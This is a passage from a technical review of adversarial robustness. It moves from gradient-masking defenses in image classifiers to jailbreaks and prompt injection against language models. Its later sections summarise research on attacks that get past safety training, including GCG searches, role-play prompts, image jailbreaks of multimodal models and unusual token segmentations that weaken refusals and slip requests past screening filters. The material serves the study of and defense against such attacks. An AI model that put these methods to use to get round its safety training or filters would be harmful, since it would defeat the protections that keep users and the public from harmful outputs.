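Here δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging largely cancels out the jumps and leaves the overall direction in which the loss rises. The attack estimated this direction from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's fell to 0.16%.

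The second result is worse than having no built-in defense, since adversarial training with ReLU gives a ResNet-18 real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues observed the same problem in several defenses. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with this activation at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is far below the original claims for the ResNet-18, perhaps because one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Combining thirty restarts of Square Attack with one of a gradient attack lowered the accuracy to 7.40%. The smoothed attack might lower it further.

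### Modules added to robust networks

k-winners-take-all requires training a new network. Some later defenses add a module to a network that already has adversarial training, which makes it easy to measure what the module contributes.

One such module is a neural ODE block. An ordinary residual layer adds a correction f(z) to its list of numbers z. A neural ODE block applies the correction continuously, by solving

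$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)$$

from time 0 to time T. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained f so that the features of each image would start near a stable equilibrium, a point z* to which nearby values return. In the simplest case, where everything returns at the same rate λ, the solution is

$$z(T)-z^*=e^{-\lambda T}\big(z(0)-z^*\big)$$

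With λ = 1 and T = 5, less than 1% of a small perturbation remains at the end, but the gradient shrinks by the same factor. An attacker who pushes the features far enough will send them to another class's equilibrium, and the gradient near the starting point gives little indication of where this can happen.

Kang and colleagues' results contain signs of this problem. They added the block to an adversarially trained wide ResNet and ran each part of AutoAttack separately. Before the change, the three gradient-based attacks left 54% to 56% accuracy, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 59%. Afterwards, the gradient-based attacks left 64% to 83% and Square Attack left 62%, so Square Attack went from the weakest of the four to the strongest. In another test, PGD left a CIFAR-10 network with 55.59% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a plain ResNet-18 left it with 34%. Kang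 and colleagues named gradient masking as a possible reason.

The CIFAR-100 results are also suspicious. A network without adversarial training had 4.33% accuracy under AutoAttack when the block ran until T = 6, and 78.80% when it ran until T = 8. It would be surprising if slightly more of the same computation removed nearly all the adversarial examples. A vanishing gradient would explain the jump more easily.

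*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) had earlier found gradient masking in a related design and traced it to the numerical method used to solve the network's differential equation. Methods that adjust their step size defeated PGD but not an attack that doesn't use gradients.

MeanSparse is simpler and needs no retraining. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training images. They then inserted this operation before every activation function:

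$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They reasoned that values close to the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can still manipulate them. With α around 0.2, ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But the output is constant near the mean, so the gradient there is exactly zero.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they ran two tests of whether masking explained the gain. The first used Square Attack, which masking shouldn't affect directly. Under this attack, a small ResNet-18 kept 60.30% accuracy with MeanSparse and 57.37% without it. This is some evidence of a real benefit, but Square Attack was much weaker than gradient attacks on the unmodified network, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case. The second test used an adaptive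 attack that avoided changing the features MeanSparse would block. It left 53.56% accuracy, still two points above the unmodified network. However, this attack still relied on gradients computed through the flat region, so it didn't address the masking.

The attack that did was the old one against rounding, which leaves MeanSparse out when computing the gradient. For the neural ODE block, the attacker made adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the modified one. RobustBench records the results on CIFAR-10, and its CIFAR-100 table adds one more case:

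| Network and added module | Without the module | With it, AutoAttack | With it, further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the corrected score is lower than that of the network without the module. Two of the differences are only 41 and 61 of the 10,000 test images, too few to show that MeanSparse does harm. The other two are each more than 200 images. The comparison is fair even though only the modified networks faced the additional attacks. Those attacks are designed to get around the module, and without it they reduce to ordinary attacks that the originals had already faced in AutoAttack. At best, then, the modules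 gave no added protection against an attacker who knew about them.

### Two surveys of broken defenses

Researchers already had good reason to think such modules might fail. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers just accepted at a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and the seventh partly.

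The two defenses that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at half the perturbation budget.

Some of the seven defenses made the network's behavior random, so the gradient changed every time the attacker computed it. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. This method and the replacement of unusable gradients with approximate ones became standard for testing new defenses.

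Two years later, designers ran adaptive attacks on nearly all their new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. Most of the defenses were no more robust than a baseline network. Their designers had typically reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

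Two of the thirteen defenses show how little it can take to mislead an attack. One network computed the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them was enough to break the defense. Another classifier relied on random sampling, and its answers varied so much that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until it was misclassified.

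Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, but they picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general. Several of the defenses also changed the training loss or tried to detect attacks instead of changing the network. A more useful finding is that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. If they are right that adaptive attacks can't be automated, a good AutoAttack score for an unusual design is only a reason to examine it more closely.

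### The multi-resolution ensemble

A more recent defense raised hopes because there seemed to be independent evidence that it worked. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a ResNet-152 several versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise, shifts and changes of color and contrast. They also attached classifiers to many of the network's internal layers, because they had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly contain evidence of a dog.

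A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' answers. It first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. Then, for each class, it takes a high-ranking score among the layers (the third highest in the released code) instead of the average, so an attacker gains little by fooling one layer very badly.

Without adversarial training, the network scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these scores to about 78% and 51%, both records at the time. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimized an image to look like a particular class to the network, the result looked like that class to a person too. Ordinary networks usually produce noise in this test, while adversarially trained ones produce recognizable features.

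Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the released code and found severe gradient masking. In a general check, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found only 60% of these examples. The random changes to the image made the loss very spiky, and CrossMax made matters worse because the layer with the third-highest score can change as the attack proceeds.

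So they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples on that easier network, and tried them on the real one. They then averaged the gradients over the random changes and tuned the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
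| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images with ten runs each, so they are uncertain by a few points, which is small compared with the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to each round's change from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the mistake, corrected their attack, and began checking the finished images with a separate program. Because a bug in an attack can make a defense look worse than it is, attacks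 need testing too.

Fort also tested a stronger version that used all 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded adaptive attack. This may be a real improvement on the 13.6%, or the attack may have been weaker. Either way, the ensemble seems to have some robustness, since ordinary networks score zero at this budget. But it is much less than adversarial training provides, as the best CIFAR-100 network in the earlier table kept 42.66%. (The versions with light adversarial training remain untested by others, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release them.)

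Fort raises a different objection to the low scores, which is that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw. At a lecture, the audience mostly called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, as the network did. This is weak evidence, because the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of answers. In Bartoldson and colleagues' more careful test, attacks changed what people saw in only about 7% of the images, so such changes can't explain most of a drop from 62% to 11%.

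The recognizable images were not reliable evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that robust networks often produce such images, but so did ME-Net, an earlier defense that also had little robustness under adaptive attack.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

The best case for building a defense into the architecture comes from networks that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. The designer of such a network can prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image. Zhang and colleagues count these proofs among three approaches that have worked so far, along with adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image.

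A network f that turns an image into a list of class scores is 1-Lipschitz if, for every image x and every change δ,

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

In words, the scores never move farther than the image does. Suppose the network gives its highest score to the correct class y. The margin M is the difference between that score and the next highest. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the difference f_y − f_k down to zero for some other class k. The most efficient way is to lower one score and raise the other equally. If the scores move a total distance of s, this changes the difference by at most √2·s, and s can't exceed the size of δ. The answer therefore can't change as long as

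$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{M}{\sqrt2}$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius, and no change to the image with a smaller ℓ2 norm can alter the network's answer. If the network scores an image 1.9 for "dog", 1.2 for "cat" and lower for everything else, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49.

The same certificate also covers per-pixel changes, but its guarantee is much weaker. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives an ℓ2 change of about 55ε, so a radius of 0.49 guarantees the answer only for changes of up to about 2.3 brightness levels. Covering the usual eight levels would require a margin of about 2.5. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the margin but make the network more sensitive by the same factor, leaving the radius unchanged.

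To build such a network, the designer limits how much each layer can enlarge a change, because these effects multiply across layers. Twenty layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it about a million times, and a margin of 0.7 would then guarantee almost nothing. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews ways to impose the limit. One is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which can rotate a list of numbers but not stretch it. Another is to use an activation function that sorts the numbers within small groups and, unlike ReLU, doesn't discard any of them. A residual connection can double a change even if the layer itself is 1-Lipschitz, but averaging the layer's input and output avoids this.

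These restrictions prevent a 1-Lipschitz network from amplifying a faint difference between two images until the classes are far apart, as an ordinary network can. It may therefore classify an image correctly but with too small a margin to guarantee much robustness.

RobustBench gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a network can lose in exchange for provable robustness. Its CIFAR-10 table has only one entry with a proven score, a five-layer convolutional network from 2020. The network isn't 1-Lipschitz and gets its proof in another way. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly and is provably correct on 32.24% under perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures, which are 40 images apart. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 from the same year scored 85.36% on unaltered images and 56.17%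 under AutoAttack, without a proof. Part of that gap comes from the first network's small size, and a result from 2020 is a poor guide to what newer certified designs can achieve.

Ordinary attention makes a transformer hard to certify because it has no overall limit on sensitivity. Take a query q that attends to two tokens whose keys and values are both s and −s. The output is

$$\frac{s\,e^{qs}-s\,e^{-qs}}{e^{qs}+e^{-qs}}=s\tanh(qs)$$

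and its slope at q = 0 is s². Tokens with larger values make the output more sensitive, without end. A designer can restore a limit by capping the size of the tokens or by changing how attention computes its weights. Transformers with a bounded sensitivity do exist, and Luo reviews several approaches, but neither the CIFAR-10 nor the CIFAR-100 table on RobustBench includes a transformer with a proven score. The bound also has to be small to be useful. If each of 12 blocks can double a change, the whole transformer can enlarge it 4,096 times, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

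## What does the image record predict for language models?

The experiments on image classifiers support five expectations about language models. An experiment could contradict any of them.

1. Comparisons between models with different training will overstate the role of architecture. Most of DeiT-S's 20-point lead over ResNet-50 disappeared when Bai and colleagues trained both networks themselves. If two language models of different design differ in robustness, the gap should shrink when one team gives both the same training.
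2. Changing a single component will bring a modest gain. Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem added at most 4.1 points against the kind of attack used in training. A component that took a language model's attack success rate from near 100% to near zero, and kept it there under strong attacks, would contradict this.
3. Training will matter more than layout. WideResNet-34-10 gained 16 points on RobustBench from better training alone. Language models with the same layout but different safety training should therefore differ more than models with different layouts and the same safety training.
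4. New designs will look strong until someone who understands them attacks them. The multi-resolution ensemble lost 51 points on CIFAR-10 this way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defenses for language models and broke most of them with attacks adapted to each.
5. Some gains against one attack will come with losses against another. Layer Scale made ConvNeXt-T slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but cost it seven points on ℓ2 attacks. This is the least certain of the five, because designers could often avoid the loss by changing something else.

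A new architecture can also look robust because the available attacks were designed for an older one. Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024) point out in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* that most comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks used attacks developed for convolutional networks. A language model with an unusual architecture could seem more robust than it is for the same reason.

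Language models also differ from image classifiers in ways that make some of these expectations harder to test.

### Text is harder to search than pixels

PGD can't take the small steps on text that it takes on images. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and following the gradient usually leads to a list that isn't the embedding of any token.

The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. Let L be a loss that falls as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants. Replacing the token at position i, whose embedding is e_i, with a token v, whose embedding is e_v, should change the loss by about

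$$\Delta L\approx (e_v-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$$

This estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore runs the model on hundreds of promising replacements at each step and keeps the best. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so the search covers almost none of them.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how much such searches can miss. They built tests with known solutions by trying up to a million token sequences in front of short pieces of text until some made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a very unlikely next token. The better of two published attacks solved only 11.1% of these tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

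Both attacks were older than GCG, and Carlini and colleagues correctly predicted that better ones would break models with safety training. Programs reliably beat people at attacking image classifiers, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that people often find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. People do this, for example, by inventing a role for the model to play or building up to a request over several turns.

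A failed attack on text is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image. A new language model design could look robust just because it makes the already difficult search for attacks a little harder, so early results will probably be too optimistic.

### No agreed limit on the attacker

Image researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image so that the right answer stays the same. Rando and colleagues explain that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything.

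Some tests of language models let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would make no sense for an image classifier, because anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers. Some successful attacks also reveal no new weakness, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker has just typed.

Researchers can still limit the attack themselves. Howe and colleagues let their gradient attack add ten tokens to the input. In two of their tasks the added tokens could not change the right answer, and in the others they checked a sample by hand. Rando and colleagues favor narrow problems like this for scientific work because researchers can use them to compare methods and measure progress. But a model that withstands ten added tokens might still be vulnerable to a persuasive story.

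The lack of a limit also makes it hard to rule out that vulnerability has only shifted. If a new language model resists GCG better, a tester can try other known attacks, but there is no standard list of them like the rough one for images.

### Judging whether an attack worked

Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses.

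*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels, using 6,642 responses that four models gave under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. When the attacker made the harmful request directly, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Two architectures could therefore appear to differ in robustness because the judge misclassifies responses from one more often.

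These accuracy figures cover only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, because people labeled only those. This excluded most of the clear refusals that judges get right. But the responses marked as harmful are the ones an attack success rate counts as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms.

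### Matching two language models

A matched comparison requires knowing how each model was trained, which developers rarely disclose. Even open models are trained very differently. Howe and colleagues note that Pythia's developers used a public collection of about 300 billion tokens, whereas Qwen2.5's developers used 18 trillion tokens that they haven't released, then trained the model in several further stages. Rando and colleagues note that developers of commercial models often update them without notice and surround them with filters. A tester may then be measuring the filter instead of the network. Most available comparisons are therefore unmatched, like those that overstated the role of architecture in image classifiers.

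The result can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared three kinds of jailbreak against seven models in their default state. They then reused the jailbreaks after adding one of five personality descriptions to the system prompt. These descriptions were unrelated to safety, and without a jailbreak the models still refused every harmful request.

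The largest change was in the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B, which rose from 2% to 58%. With a different attack, the rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five descriptions raised the success rate. Testing five descriptions makes some small increases likely by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 56 points.

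Unlike image classifiers, language models can take a system prompt, and the same prompt could have very different effects on different models and attacks. Using one prompt for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because another prompt might change the ranking. A researcher comparing two language model designs should test both under several prompts.

### Which text to trust

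An image classifier treats the whole picture as evidence, but a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and material from strangers, such as web pages and emails, as one sequence of tokens. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it. "Forward this file to Anna" is a legitimate request if the user types it and a prompt injection if a stranger puts it in an email.

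Designers can therefore mark where each piece of text came from and train or build the model to obey only some of it, an option they never had with image classifiers. The image record can't predict how well this will work. But it suggests testing any such design with attacks made specifically for that design, especially since Rando and colleagues find that developers mostly train models against known prompt injections.

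The success of a prompt injection is often easier to measure than that of a jailbreak, because a tester can check whether the model took a specific action, such as sending a file. But the test requires a realistic environment with working tools, and building one takes much more effort than collecting a set of labeled images.

### What an image encoder adds

Many language models also accept images. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the same form as token embeddings. An attacker with the weights can follow the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels, so the methods that work on image classifiers also work on these models.

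Carlini and colleagues used PGD on images to make three systems that combine a language model with image input produce toxic phrases, and succeeded every time. Two of the systems contained Vicuna, a language model with safety training. When they attacked Vicuna through text, changing up to 30 tokens, they succeeded at most 8% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the image attack had no tight limit on the size of the change, but adding images clearly made the model easier to attack.

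LLaVA required the smallest changes, averaging 0.86 in ℓ2 size, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the other systems. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, although these averages suggest a factor of three to five. They attribute the difference to implementation details. The systems differed in their encoders, connecting networks and training, any of which could be responsible.

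Some newer designs convert images into discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a small network to approximate the conversion smoothly. Their images broke the model's refusals on 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 63.8% for GCG, and took about a third as much computation as GCG. However, they measured the 71.3% with the approximation still in place, and the success rate fell to 47.5% with the model's real conversion step. Discrete image tokens therefore made the attack harder but didn't remove the weakness.

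The connection between the encoder and the language model also seems to affect transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and reports that image jailbreaks made on one rarely worked on another. Some transferred between models that started from identical weights, but none transferred between models trained to use images in one stage and models trained to do so in two. The paper concludes that how image information enters the language model matters. That is plausible, but the number of stages is part of the training, so the result isn't evidence about architecture alone.

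An image can also get past safety training that works well on text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten models a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown in an image. The models refused 10% to 93% of the time when the image showed something harmful, and 62% to 100% of the time when it contained a harmful request in writing. Every model refused the written requests more often. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because a picture can leave it unclear what the user wants.

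The pattern appeared both in models whose developers added an encoder later and in models released as natively multimodal, so changing the overall design didn't remove it. Training or reasoning mode may matter more. Qwen3.5-9B refused the harmful images 93.4% of the time, but its reasoning variant refused only 50.8% of the time.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training matters more than architecture. The paper tests versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, perturbing the images by up to 8/255 to spoil the model's captions and scoring each caption by its similarity to human-written ones. With the standard encoder, the average score fell from 100.3 to 1.09 under the strongest attack. With an encoder of the same design and size that had adversarial pre-training on a huge collection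 of images and captions, the score under attack was 41.57. The next larger encoder with the same kind of training raised it only to about 44.

Malik and colleagues found that adversarially training the rest of the system did not make up for a fragile encoder. With the standard encoder, the score on unaltered images fell to 54.8 and the score under the strongest attack was zero. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the score under attack by 1.9 points.

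Malik and colleagues also added random noise to each image before the standard encoder processed it. This raised its scores under attack to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. But they acknowledge that the noise doesn't protect against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system, and they recommend it only as a black-box defense.

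## Does tokenization change how easily a language model is attacked?

Changing how a vision transformer cuts up its input image helped against some attacks. Most language models also receive their input in pieces, which a tokenizer cuts from the text. This creates a weakness, because models often understand text that has been cut in an unusual way but are less likely to refuse it. Models that read raw bytes avoid this problem and handle some kinds of messy text better, but there is little evidence on whether they are harder to attack.

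### One string, many segmentations

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds the joined pair. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then processes new text by applying the same joins in the same order, so a given string always produces the same tokens.

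A string can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together spell the same word. A string of n letters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or 64 for "penguin", but a split is valid only if every piece is in the vocabulary. Models are normally trained only on the tokenizer's standard split.

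Models can read many segmentations that their tokenizers wouldn't normally produce. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks using randomly chosen segmentations of the text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this ability to models recovering whole words from the characters internally. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the ability varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

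Zheng, Liu and colleagues traced the ability to handle text split into unusual tokens to instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and responses. Before that stage, models seemed to understand such text but treat it as misspelled, and they reproduced the supposed misspellings in their output.

### Unusual segmentations weaken refusals

Safety training also uses the standard segmentation. Geh and colleagues argue that pre-training uses enough text for a word's meaning to carry over to its other segmentations, but that safety training uses too little for refusals to carry over. A model would then understand many inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse.

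To test this, they searched for segmentations of harmful requests that made three open models more likely to comply, without changing a letter of the request. They compared this with GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text to add to the request, and FFA, which puts the request into a fixed template. An automated judge scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1. These are the average scores on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests:

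| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| New segmentation only | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| AutoDAN and new segmentation | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

A new segmentation raised the score on every model, but it was the strongest single attack only on Llama 3. Llama 3 was also the most resistant of the three to AutoDAN and FFA, so the ranking of the models depends on the attack. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's developers may have trained it on known jailbreaks, deliberately or not. If so, that training didn't extend to unusual segmentations.

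The same segmentations also helped harmful requests get past separate models that screen them. The share of harmful requests missed rose from 3.3% to 16.2% for LlamaGuard and from 53.3% to 63.3% for ShieldGemma. The search had targeted the chat models, so a search aimed at the filters might get more requests past them.

The practical danger is fairly narrow. The attacker must be able to submit tokens instead of text, and needs the model's output probabilities to run the search. A service that accepts only text applies its own tokenizer, which blocks the attack. Anyone with an open model's weights can submit any tokens, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that they could instead train the model not to refuse.

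### Misspellings chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can submit only text can still change the tokens by misspelling words. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) calls the evidence mixed on whether character- and byte-level models are safer, even though a misspelling changes their input only slightly.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found the reverse under deliberate attack. Their classifiers judged whether movie reviews were positive. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace one letter inside a word, leaving the first and last letters unchanged, and tried each permitted change until one flipped the answer. Human readers checked 50 successful attacks and found that 48 had preserved the review's sentiment.

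| What the classifier reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The first three classifiers are similar recurrent networks trained on the same reviews, so they are fairly well matched. BERT is a pre-trained transformer and differs from them in much more than its input. The word-level network maps every word outside its vocabulary to the same "unknown" symbol, so most misspellings of a word have the same effect. The character-level network receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives the attacker more chances to find one that works. A test with random typos could miss this weakness because it doesn't search for the most damaging typo.

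Reducing the number of distinct inputs an attacker could give BERT made it more robust to misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues put a word recognizer in front of BERT to correct the spelling, which raised accuracy under one edit from 45.8% to 75.0%. Adversarial training raised it only to 47.0%. The recognizer that protected BERT best was not the most accurate one, but it replaced every word it failed to recognize with "a", so many different misspellings led to the same input.

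### Re-tokenizing the input

The simplest defense against unusual segmentations is to turn the submitted tokens back into text and apply the standard tokenizer. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because different tokens sometimes produce the same text. Llama 3's vocabulary has 309,862 such pairs. The loss could inconvenience people with good reasons to submit tokens, but it doesn't seem to let the attacker control the segmentation again.

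Jain and colleagues considered a different kind of re-tokenization, which breaks the prompt's tokens into smaller ones to disrupt attack strings such as GCG's. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that re-tokenization cut the average attack success rate on small models to nearly 20% for most attacks, although the rate stayed between 20% and 60% for some models. Part of the protection came from models misunderstanding the prompt. One model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft", which made a harmful request look harmless.

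If the new segmentation is random, this defense could also make a model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. When Geh and colleagues randomly sampled segmentations of one such request, those far from the standard segmentation tended to get more compliant answers. An attacker who knew about the defense could also search for a prompt that works under many segmentations, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness in image defenses. Jain and colleagues thought defenses might hold up better for text than they had for images because text is harder to search over, but Nasr and colleagues' later attacks are evidence against this.

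### Training on varied segmentations

Another remedy keeps the tokenizer but shows the model many segmentations of the same text during training. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested this on a Llama model with a billion weights, using word games such as counting the letters in a word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 94.0% with the standard segmentation. Random segmentations lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points, and segmentations chosen to cause errors lowered it to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on evenly sampled segmentations raised accuracy under attack to 69.6% without making the model slower to run.

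How the training segmentations are sampled matters much more under attack than under random testing. An earlier method, StochasTok, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller tokens. With enough splitting, a model trained with StochasTok lost only 0.3 points on random segmentations, but it did clearly worse under attack than models trained on evenly sampled segmentations. StochasTok can't cut "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is also a token, because its first split must produce one of them. An attacker can search among the segmentations that StochasTok misses.

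Steger and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a new segmentation can move the output of a one-layer transformer. The limit grows like √k, where k is the largest number of token changes allowed, and it also depends on the size of the weights. This supports the idea that training can help by making the network less sensitive, but it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker can find a harmful segmentation.

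Random segmentation hurts performance on word games unusually badly because the answers depend on individual letters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given ten examples in its prompt lost 13.6 points on word games, but only 1.9 points on questions about everyday physical situations. Steger and colleagues didn't test refusals, so it remains unknown whether safety training on varied segmentations would stop the attack that Geh and colleagues found.

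### Byte-level models and noisy text

A byte-level model reads text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store it, usually one per English letter. *ByT5* (2021) introduced an early large model of this kind and tested it on text with dropped characters, repeated characters and changed capitals. Byte sequences are several times longer than token sequences, which makes such models slow, so newer designs group the bytes inside the network. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) groups them into patches of varying length, and H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide them.

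The H-Net paper trained its models on the same text with about the same computation, then tested them on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the likeliest of four continuations. The last column averages five kinds of noise:

| Model | Clean text | Letters dropped | All capitals | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with tokenizer | 54.5% | 29.9% | 38.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer on bytes | 40.5% | 28.1% | 38.5% | 30.7% |
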